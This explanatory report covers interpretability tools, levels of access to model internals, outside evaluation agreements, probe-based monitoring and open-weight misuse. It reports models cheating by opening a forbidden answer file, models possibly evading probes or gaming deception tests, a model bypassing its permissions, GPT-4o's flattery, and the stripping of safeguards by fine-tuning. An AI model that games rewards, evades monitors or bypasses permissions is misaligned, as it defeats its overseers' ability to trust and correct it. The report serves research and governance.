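# Who should control the internals of AI models as interpretability tools spread

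## What model internals are and what control over them consists of

A large language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into more text by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers. The companies that build these models design the training process that sets the numbers, but no programmer chooses the numbers themselves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of interpretability research, that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind the abilities their models acquire. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those mechanisms. Its tools read what a model computes between receiving a question and answering it, and some can also change that computation while it runs.

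AI laboratories were at first the main users of interpretability tools. Companies now sell them, researchers publish them as free software, and laboratories have begun to let outside assessors use them on unreleased models. As a result, the question of who may inspect a model's internals, and who may alter them, has moved from research into contracts and legislation.

### Weights, activations and features

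A model's internals are its weights and activations. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them has a working copy of the model.

Activations are the intermediate lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text, and they last only as long as the computation. The model converts each piece of the incoming text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute a new list from the old one. Two people who send different prompts to the same model use the same weights but produce different activations. In the three open models that Sadeghi and Becker examined in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), each list holds several thousand numbers, and each model has 32 or 48 layers.

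Each position in the list is often called a neuron. Single neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, so researchers look for patterns across many positions at once. A feature is such a pattern, usually a direction in the space of activations, that corresponds more or less well to a concept a person can name. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it remains unproven. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) illustrates it with the direction that leads from "English" to "Russian", and states that nobody knows precisely why methods built on the hypothesis work.

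Researchers commonly find a direction in one of two ways. They can record the model's activations on texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, then compute what separates the two groups. A small classifier built this way is called a probe. Or they can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once, and then try to name the features.

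### Reading and steering in three numbers

Suppose a model's activations are only three numbers long, and its activation at some layer on some prompt is h = (2, 1, 0). Earlier work has produced the direction v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the concept "this conversation is a test". This direction has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1.

To read the feature, multiply the two lists position by position and add up:

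h·v = (2 × 0) + (1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6

A probe compares this score with a threshold that its builder chose using labelled examples. If the threshold is 3, the probe classifies the concept as absent. The probe does not change the model's answer.

To steer, add a multiple of the direction to the activation before the next layer receives it. With a strength of 5:

h + 5v = (2, 1, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (2, 4, 4)

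The reading is now 2.4 + 3.2 = 5.6, well above the threshold, and every later layer computes from the altered list. Subtracting 0.6v from h instead gives (2, 0.64, −0.48), whose reading is exactly 0, so the feature is gone. This is the standard method, and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes it as the activation plus a coefficient times a direction. It doesn't change the weights, so the original model is back as soon as someone stops adding 5v. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on chosen data.

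The same two operations work on real systems at least some of the time. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the researchers trained probes to detect visual concepts in images, then added or subtracted the probes' directions while the model responded to the prompt "Describe the image briefly." In the examples they present, the description of the targeted concept changed and the rest stayed accurate.

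### What the toy leaves out

The reading rises from 0.6 to 5.6 because adding five lengths of v raises the reading along v by five in any model, even one whose later layers ignore that direction. The higher reading is therefore no evidence that the model's behaviour has changed. A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies a concept, so *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, used steering to check its probes. If a push along the direction changes the output, the model uses that direction.

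Steering one concept can also unintentionally change others. Suppose a second concept has the direction (0, 1, 0). Its reading rises from 1 to 4 after the intervention because the two directions overlap. Some overlap is hard to avoid because a model has thousands of dimensions but represents far more concepts than that. A stronger push disturbs the overlapping concepts more.

The best direction for reading a concept is not necessarily the best one for steering, although the toy uses v for both. Suppose the average activation for texts with the concept differs from the average for texts without it by (0, 3, 4), which points along v. Suppose also that the three numbers vary independently within each group of texts, with a variance of 4 for the third and 1 for the others. A good classifier gives the noisy third number less weight by dividing each difference by its variance, which gives (0, 3,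 1), a rather different direction. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two kinds, on truthfulness and on sentiment, while holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was either the plain difference of averages or closer to it than the best direction for reading was. Their models are small (8 to 12 billion weights), and the exact best steering direction shifted with the texts and the layer. But the basic difference between reading and steering directions held up well, so someone who can detect a concept well cannot necessarily steer it well.

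The toy example takes v as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction extracted after training varies with the extraction procedure. It also depends on the examples used. A lay guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten imagines a probe for cats whose builders tried only some contexts, when the model might have separate directions for cats as pets, in biology and as metaphor.

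Even a sound direction may work only partly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to steer Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to end a couplet with "mouse" instead of its usual "rabbit". This worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

### Degrees of access

Everything so far assumes that the person with the tool has access to h, which most people don't. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024).

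A person with black-box access can only send inputs and study outputs. A model's written reasoning, where the developer shows it, counts as output because it is text the model produces. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or certain activations. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Gradients measure how a small change at any point inside the model would alter the result. In the toy example, a black-box user sees neither h nor the 0.6, a grey-box user might see one or both, and a white-box user can replace h with h + 5v.

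Papers use the middle term, grey-box, in different ways. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes the ability to observe activations as grey-box and the ability to view and change them as white-box. Casper and colleagues list activations among the things grey-box access can include, yet their table of techniques allows interpretability work only at higher levels of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, uses grey-box to mean access to the logs, prompts and configuration of a deployed product, without any model internals. A laboratory that announces "grey-box access" therefore tells the public little unless it lists the signals that access includes.

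People can also have access to a model's internals without possessing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an outsider run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy the weights. This is one form of structured access, in which an interface permits some operations and withholds the weights.

Open-weight and closed models differ in who holds the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which gives them full white-box access. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and others can use the model only through an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them.

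### Why a published tool does not give control

Interpretability tools take a model's activations as input, but the interfaces through which companies sell their best models generally return answers without activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents software for experiments on open-weight models, lists the lack of access to activations and gradients through commercial interfaces as one of the main obstacles to outside research.

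The "mouse" experiment used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, then published the training code and finished versions for open models such as Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, as The Decoder reported in *AI safety tests have a new problem*. To apply the code to Claude, an outsider would also need Claude's activations and a copy of Claude to build the translator from, and Anthropic has released neither.

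Anthropic followed the same pattern in 2026 when it announced that it had found a kind of mental workspace inside Claude. It released code for the core methods and helped set up a public demonstration that runs on open-weight models. The outside commentaries that accompanied the research, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, include an independent replication of some of the findings, also on an open-weight model. Such a replication can support the method but cannot confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

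An outsider can't directly carry a direction found in an open model over to a closed one, because the two models' activations have different lengths and different axes. Sadeghi and Becker did move directions between models, and the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance. But they did it by fitting a translation between the two sets of activations on the same neutral texts, which again requires activations from both models.

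Access to a model's internals is also of little use without computing power and tools. Most of the free tools are designed for users who host the model themselves, and *eDIF* (2025), which describes a shared European computing service for this research, calls that a significant barrier for large models. Someone with the weights and enough computers but no tools can record millions of activations without understanding any of them. Tools and access can therefore spread separately, and a law or company policy can speed up or slow down one without affecting the other.

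### Five powers

"Control over internals" bundles together several things that a person might be able to do:

1. To read internals: to see activations or weights and run probes and other tools on them.
2. To steer: to alter activations while the model runs.
3. To grant or refuse access to others, and to set its terms.
4. To publish what an examination finds.
5. To compel access or changes when the holder of the model would rather not allow them.

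An interface can offer one of the first two without the other, though they are easy to confuse because white-box access provides both. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks for them separately in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). It wants outside evaluators to see intermediate activations, and also to have "steerable endpoints" so that they can suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test, as Anthropic does in its own evaluations.

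*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) similarly breaks access down into which part of the model is involved, what use is permitted and which group is permitted to use it. Reading and steering are two such uses. The power to publish concerns what happens after access has been used, and the power to compel applies when access is refused.

Different parties can hold the five, as OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors show. One assessor, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who decide what to change, according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire therefore reads the internals and may publish what it learns as the work goes on. Apollo Research, another of the four, will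 publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. OpenAI keeps the power to grant access. In many cases it approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

None of the four can compel anything, since OpenAI entered the agreements voluntarily. Legislatures have that power, and some have begun to use it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028.

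Other laboratories set different limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access like an employee's, and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Even there, access and publication rights were negotiated separately. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of that account.

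It is still an open question how the five powers should be divided among developers, auditors, governments, business customers, users and the public, and whether the same division can suit both a model that anyone can download and one that never leaves its developer's servers.

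## Which tools are available, to whom, and how well they work

In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to a steered model for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* (Anthropic, 2024) describes how the company found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and turned it up. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend ten dollars, and it brought up the bridge in reply to most other questions too. Users could see the effects of steering, but Anthropic chose the feature and its strength, and nobody outside the company could read the model's activations. People outside the laboratories have since gained the ability to choose what to steer and to read activations, almost entirely on open-weight models.

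### Free feature sets and software

Training a sparse autoencoder on a large model takes a lot of computing, so a published one saves others most of the work. Google DeepMind released more than 400 in July 2024 under the name Gemma Scope. They cover every layer of the open-weight Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and some layers of the 27-billion version. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family, whose models have 270 million to 27 billion weights. A user who runs one of these models can list the features active on each word of a text and use those features to steer the model.

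Neuronpedia, a website started in 2023, lets people study a model without running it themselves. Visitors can look up a feature, see a machine-written label for it and the texts that activate it most, and try their own prompts. For one Llama 3.3 70B feature set, outside programs can also request the features that a prompt activates most strongly, in batches of up to four prompts of at most 256 tokens (word fragments) each. Neuronpedia has since enabled steering for that set too. People can explore a model within these request limits, but the limits are far too low for monitoring an AI agent through a long task.

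Anthropic open-sourced its circuit-tracing software in May 2025. A circuit trace is a graph showing which of a model's active features contributed to which others in producing a particular answer. The user can then change a feature's value and see whether the answer changes. The first release worked on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, both much smaller than commercial models, and later versions added several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered a circuit tracer, natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words.

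### Goodfire's products

Goodfire has turned the same methods into products. In September 2024 it released a free preview, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that let users browse the features of Llama-3-8B and turn them up or down. Three months later it launched Ember, a paid service that ran Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on Goodfire's computers and gave customers' programs access to the models' features. Goodfire named the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Apollo Research and the testing company Haize Labs among its early users. According to Contrary Research, customers could adjust features to shape the model's output or use them to build classifiers. They could search for a feature by description, look for features that separate two sets of examples, or type a request and have the software select features. Goodfire excluded some features from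 the catalogue, such as those tied to malicious behaviour.

In January 2025, Goodfire released the sparse autoencoders behind its service for free (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The 70B release covers only layer 50 of the model's 80 layers, so users need other tools to study what the model represents at other layers.

In a notice added in February 2026, Goodfire describes its demonstration interface and its API, which customers' programs used to connect to the service, as deprecated. Customers who had built on the hosted service depended on Goodfire's willingness to keep it running, unlike people who had downloaded the feature set and the Llama weights.

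Goodfire's main product is now Silico, which applies interpretability tools to a customer's existing model. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, it combines a workspace for training and debugging models with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. The research firm Verdantix reports that individual researchers can download a macOS version and companies can install Silico on their own infrastructure. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives the price for companies as $1,000 a month per user. Research engagements with Goodfire's own engineers can cost seven figures, so many more companies can afford the expertise through Silico.

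Goodfire also offers a monitor through Baseten, a company that hosts AI models for businesses. The monitor flags sessions that look bad, so customers don't have to find useful features and decide what to do with them, as Ember's customers did. It is the easiest of the products to use, but its value depends heavily on its rate of false alarms.

### How near the frontier public inspection comes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. In *On Kimi K3*, written in July 2026 before the model's weights were released, Mowshowitz put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought its benchmark scores overstated its abilities. If estimates in this range still hold in November 2026, the best open models can do roughly what the best closed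 ones could between May and July.

That is close to the frontier, but only for people who can run such a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each.

In August 2026, Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, ran a small test of the Jacobian lens on Kimi K3. It compared a run about arithmetic with a run about citrus fruit, checking the lens's ten highest-ranked words at each position. Arithmetic words appeared at 9 of 10 positions in the first run and citrus words at 8 of 10 in the second, and neither set appeared in the other run. Across ten such examples with two word lists each, every list had at least one match. One match per list is a low bar, and Fireworks AI sells access to the model. Still, the test shows that an outside business could get sensible readings from one of the largest open models within weeks.

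Feature sets take longer to build. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes a first attempt on Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the same series. Goodfire had to record one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second that would have taken 347 days, so the engineers first had to build a faster system. Goodfire did get steering to work at this scale. In February 2026 the podcast Latent Space showed it turning a "Gen-Z slang" feature on and off in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, while the model kept using its software tools correctly.

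The large models with free, ready-made feature sets tend to be much older than the closed models people worry about. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, and that month Goodfire (2024) believed it was the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools. Nearly two years later, people can still browse its features, but closed models have advanced, so the gap for anyone relying on free feature sets is better measured in years than in months.

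Weights also don't show how a model was trained. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its post-training materials as well as its weights, and Ai2 (2026) describes how Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour. The work concerned preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. An outsider who has only the weights can find a bad behaviour and perhaps a direction for it, but can't look up the training examples that produced it.

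### Who can read and steer what today

Someone with a web browser can read the features of a few dozen open models on short prompts, and steer some of them. Someone with rented computers and the skill to use them can read and alter every layer of any open-weight model that fits on those computers, and can serve the steered version to other people. Neither can read or steer activations in the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

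Paying for a closed model gives a customer very little extra access to its internals. *Rogue AI Agents* points out that a business customer can inspect outputs, tool calls and logs but generally not activations, and so has to trust the provider with that layer. The same essay reports training custom probes on open-weight models. A customer who wants to read internals can therefore switch to an open model, but would have to host it and accept a somewhat weaker model.

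Laboratory employees with the right permissions can use every technique that the public can use on open models, but on the strongest models and before release. They also read the activations that customers' prompts produce, which the customers can't do themselves. Google has put probes that look for misuse into the public versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic also uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, Booth reports for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026).

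### Steering against prompting

All this access would give people a good deal of control if steering worked well. The best-known test of steering is AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in January 2025. They took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it read fluently. The benchmark combines the three grades with a harmonic mean, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them scores zero overall, even if it includes the concept.

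Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. Steering with sparse autoencoder features scored below 0.2, and steering with the plain difference of averages did only slightly better. A direction trained specifically for steering scored about 0.5. Prompting, the strongest method, was thus available to anyone who could write to a model, while the sparse autoencoder features that a user of Neuronpedia or Ember would have used were among the weakest.

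Part of the poor result came from the choice of features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov showed later in 2025 that some features respond to a concept in the input while others promote it in the output, and that features often don't do both. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods that need labelled training data. This fits the difference between reading and steering directions that Sadeghi and Becker measured. A label describes what a feature responds to, so it is a poor guide to what turning up the feature will do.

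AxBench also measures only one use of steering, making a model discuss a given topic, which prompting can do without access to activations. Steering is more interesting where prompting fails. For example, Apollo Research asks for a way to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, and an instruction to ignore the test would reveal the test. AxBench is good evidence against the idea that adjusting a feature gives precise control over a model, but it provides little evidence about how well steering works for concealment or suppression.

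Developers can also use a reading to change the weights. In November 2026 Goodfire presented a method that does this during training. In one experiment, which Booth describes, the researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told the models not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct solutions, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then added a penalty whenever a probe detected the cheating, and says this sharply reduced the behaviour. So far it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest. A model could also learn to cheat in a way that the probe doesn't detect. If the method works on larger models, whoever trains them will benefit first, because it requires access to the training process as well as the activations.

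### Detecting a concept

Reading has a better record than steering, at least for detecting whether a known property is present. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In AxBench's detection test, the plain difference of averages scored about 0.94 and the sparse autoencoder features about 0.70, so the simpler method, which also takes less compute, again did better.

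Other comparisons from 2025 mostly agree. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 datasets, including hard cases with few examples, wrong labels or a mismatch between training and test data. Probes built on sparse autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes detected harmful intent better than sparse autoencoders, and announced in March 2025 that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) adds that different teams who mapped the features of the same model produced different maps.

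Sparse autoencoder probes have outperformed other probes in some studies. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that they beat probes on raw activations when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. It also found that adding a prompt about the task could considerably improve raw probes, especially when training data were scarce or unlike the test data. In October 2025, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reported on a system that finds personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Sparse autoencoder probes generalized from synthetic training messages to real ones much better than other probes did. The result is plausible, but an independent replication would be welcome because Goodfire sells this technology. Both studies suggest that sparse autoencoder features may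 be worth the extra resources when the builder lacks good examples of the text the probe will encounter in use.

A few labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run can improve it a lot. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* started from probes with a mean AUROC of 0.91. Adding 32 such examples raised it to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than the score of a prompted Llama model with 70 billion weights. Service providers have such examples in their logs, but an outside researcher with an identical probe usually doesn't, so publishing tools doesn't remove the providers' advantage.

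Google had the same problem at a larger scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that its probes for detecting prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that would help with cyberattacks failed to generalise under some changes that occur in real use. The best arrangement paired a probe with a second language model prompted to act as a classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already produced. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research, notes that this pairing reduced both computation and error, and that work on Constitutional Classifiers++ had a similar result in the same month.

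### What a false-alarm rate means in practice

A detector can have an excellent score and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Press summaries of the monitor that Goodfire offers through Baseten state that it catches 93 per cent of bad sessions and flags 5.5 per cent of safe ones. Suppose a company runs a million sessions and 1,000 of them are bad:

- bad sessions caught: 0.93 × 1,000 = 930
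- safe sessions flagged: 0.055 × 999,000 ≈ 54,900

About one flag in sixty is correct. At two minutes per flag, a person would need more than 1,800 hours to check them all. Figures reported earlier in the press, a 94 per cent detection rate and an 8.7 per cent false alarm rate, would give 940 catches and about 86,900 false alarms. The newer figures give ten fewer catches and some 32,000 fewer false alarms. That is much better overall, but the great majority of flags are still wrong.

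The share of flags that are correct depends on how common bad sessions are. If 10,000 of the million sessions are bad, about one flag in seven is correct. In a training run where half the sessions involve cheating, 94 per cent of flags are correct. Reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it, can be that common in training. The models in Goodfire's maths experiment cheated nearly every time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes meant to detect this behaviour efficiently in real time. A monitor with the same error rates could be dependable for a laboratory training a model but raise too many false alarms for a business using one.

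When bad sessions are rare, the usual remedy for false alarms is a second check. Suppose a slower classifier checks every flagged session, confirms 90 per cent of the bad ones and clears 98 per cent of the false alarms. That leaves 837 bad sessions and about 1,100 safe ones, so more than two in five of the remaining flags are correct. *Detecting High Stakes Interactions* recommends a version of this in which the slower classifier checks only the cases where the probe's output is least certain. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes, but both may well flag safe sessions that look suspicious. A company can use a single probe to choose which sessions to examine, but if it cut off every session the probe flagged, it would interrupt about 59 legitimate users for each bad one.

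### Explaining why a model did something

Detecting a property is easier than explaining behaviour, and people tend to mean the latter when they speak of understanding a model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help explain behaviour. They reasoned that a good explanation should predict what happens when circumstances change. For example, if a model makes a coding error because a parameter has a misleading name, renaming the parameter should prevent the error.

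An automated pipeline first collected odd behaviours from a model's ordinary responses. For each behaviour, an AI agent edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reran the model and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. This produced thousands of edits with known effects. A second AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this agent saw only the transcript, while others could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

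None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and three families of predicting agents, even after efforts to get the agents to use the tools better. The natural language autoencoder did help in the coding case, because its output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the readings left out what mattered or misled the agent. They nearly always mentioned both the supposed cause and the behaviour, but these were usually already visible in the transcript, and the readings almost never stated that the cause had led to the behaviour.

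Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which relies on such tools in the safety reports that accompany its models, so the finding casts doubt on their employer's practice. They note two limits to it. Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal signs of doing so. Anthropic's reports also tend to make claims about what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, rather than about what caused its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues respond to this second point that such a claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, which is itself a causal claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these readings are suggestive evidence at most until an experiment confirms them. That caution seems warranted, because the researchers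 chose these tools for having helped in earlier tests on specially fine-tuned models, and the tools then failed on behaviour that nobody had planted.

A tool built from the model under study may share its blind spots. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment with models trained to have one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on submarines in military contexts. The researchers built one activation oracle on an Italian-food model, another on a submarine model and a third on a small model with neither quirk. They then gave all three activations from prompts unrelated to food or submarines. Each oracle built on a quirky model missed its own quirk in the model it was reading but detected the other quirk. Natural language autoencoders, as copies of the model under study, may have the same weakness, though the experiment did not test them. A laboratory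 can guard against this by building the tool on a different model.

Some researchers think the main problem has always been the tools. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in October 2026 that single neurons, which the field had largely given up on as units of meaning, are mostly legible. His work particularly interested Sam Altman during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. One well-known neuron in an image model responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects, which would explain why it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a snail's shell. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL,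 an early language model. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have a main meaning. Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* against treating this as a rise from 1.7 per cent, because the two figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has the deeper objection that knowing most of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects, for example, might form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks, and Cammarata's figures don't show what such combinations do. If Cammarata is broadly right, however, people will depend less on specially trained feature sets, and anyone who holds a model's weights will be able to start interpreting it at once.

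## Misuse of open models and the dispute over publishing interpretability research

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can read and steer the model's internals, because whoever runs the model has access to its activations. The developer can no longer refuse access, since anyone with a copy can pass it on.

The developer of a closed model can withdraw a bad release. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a better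 version, but every existing copy of the old one would still work.

Many of the protections around a closed model are outside the model. The provider filters prompts and answers, checks who its customers are and closes the accounts of people who break its rules. Someone running a downloaded model can leave all of this out. The model still has its safety training, which taught it to refuse harmful requests, but the person running it can weaken that training by altering the model's weights or activations, and the developer cannot see them do it.

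### Documented misuse and what interpretability adds

The clearest evidence of harm involves image generators. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation among others, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found variants made for malicious tasks. But the number of modified models is a poor measure of harm, because some people who download a model that never refuses presumably want it for harmless purposes, and nobody can observe what the rest do with it.

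These cases involve fine-tuning, which requires no understanding of a model's internals, so nearly all of this misuse would probably have happened without interpretability research.

Interpretability could still make some misuse easier. *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026), a blog post, favours using these methods for defence but concedes that an adversary can also use them to find and steer a behaviour. But someone who wants a model without safeguards can already download a fine-tuned one. The useful measure is how much risk interpretability adds to what people could do anyway, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call marginal risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. By that standard, interpretability seems to add little to misuse at present.

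This estimate could be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested safeguards against fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues note, and know much less about how well those safeguards withstand other changes to a model.

Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits who can misuse them directly. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. The direct risk is concentrated in the more capable groups. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and then an ordinary user only has to download it. The difficulty of the first modification therefore matters less than whether the people who manage it share their work.

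### When a model is safe enough to release

In their framework, Tse and colleagues try to turn these differences into a procedure for deciding on a release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework together. Its central rule is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't compensate for a dangerous ability by controlling how people use the model.

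Tse and colleagues ask assessors to consider together where people will deploy a model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The first three determine how much danger a release creates. If a model is good at finding software flaws and people can use it only through an interface, the developer can watch for suspicious requests and block the accounts that make them. If the model is released openly, assessors have to assume that the most capable downloader will remove the safeguards and use its full capabilities. The same release becomes less dangerous if defenders have already used similar models to repair the most important software, so a model could be too risky to release this year and acceptable next year.

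The assessment puts a model into one of three zones. In the green zone the developer releases the weights in full, in the yellow zone it restricts access or releases the model in stages, and in the red zone it suspends the release. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3, from August 2026, in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then gave wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

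Staging gives a developer time to find problems while it can still cancel the release, but it provides no protection after the last stage, when the restrictions end. A yellow-zone model should therefore reach that stage only if testing has shown it to be safer than feared or if defenders have caught up. The framework relies on overall judgement here, not a numerical test, and a developer in a hurry could probably talk itself into a green rating. One of the framework's two authors also has a commercial interest in releasing models. Small increases in risk can add up over releases that each look acceptable, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the threshold periodically.

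Even so, the framework goes beyond what most developers have done. Under it, testing how dangerous a model becomes after hostile fine-tuning is a necessary step before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### The dispute over publishing

Interpretability researchers have argued for years about whether to publish their work. They mostly worry that a better understanding of how models work might help AI companies build more capable ones before anyone knows how to make them safe. They worry less about criminals with downloaded models. In this debate, "capabilities" research makes models more powerful, and "alignment" research tries to make them do what people intend.

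The case for publishing is much the same as in other sciences. Alignment is probably too hard for a few small groups to solve alone, and people outside those groups can only build on work they can read. Publishing also helps others find mistakes, helps newcomers enter the field, and attracts academics who might otherwise work on capabilities.

One argument against publishing interpretability research is that it could speed up AI progress. A finding might improve a model directly or give someone the idea for a better design. Interpretability tools might also shorten trial and error by showing engineers what a model has learned. Another worry is that developers could train models to pass published tests for deception, and that those models might still deceive in ways the tests don't cover.

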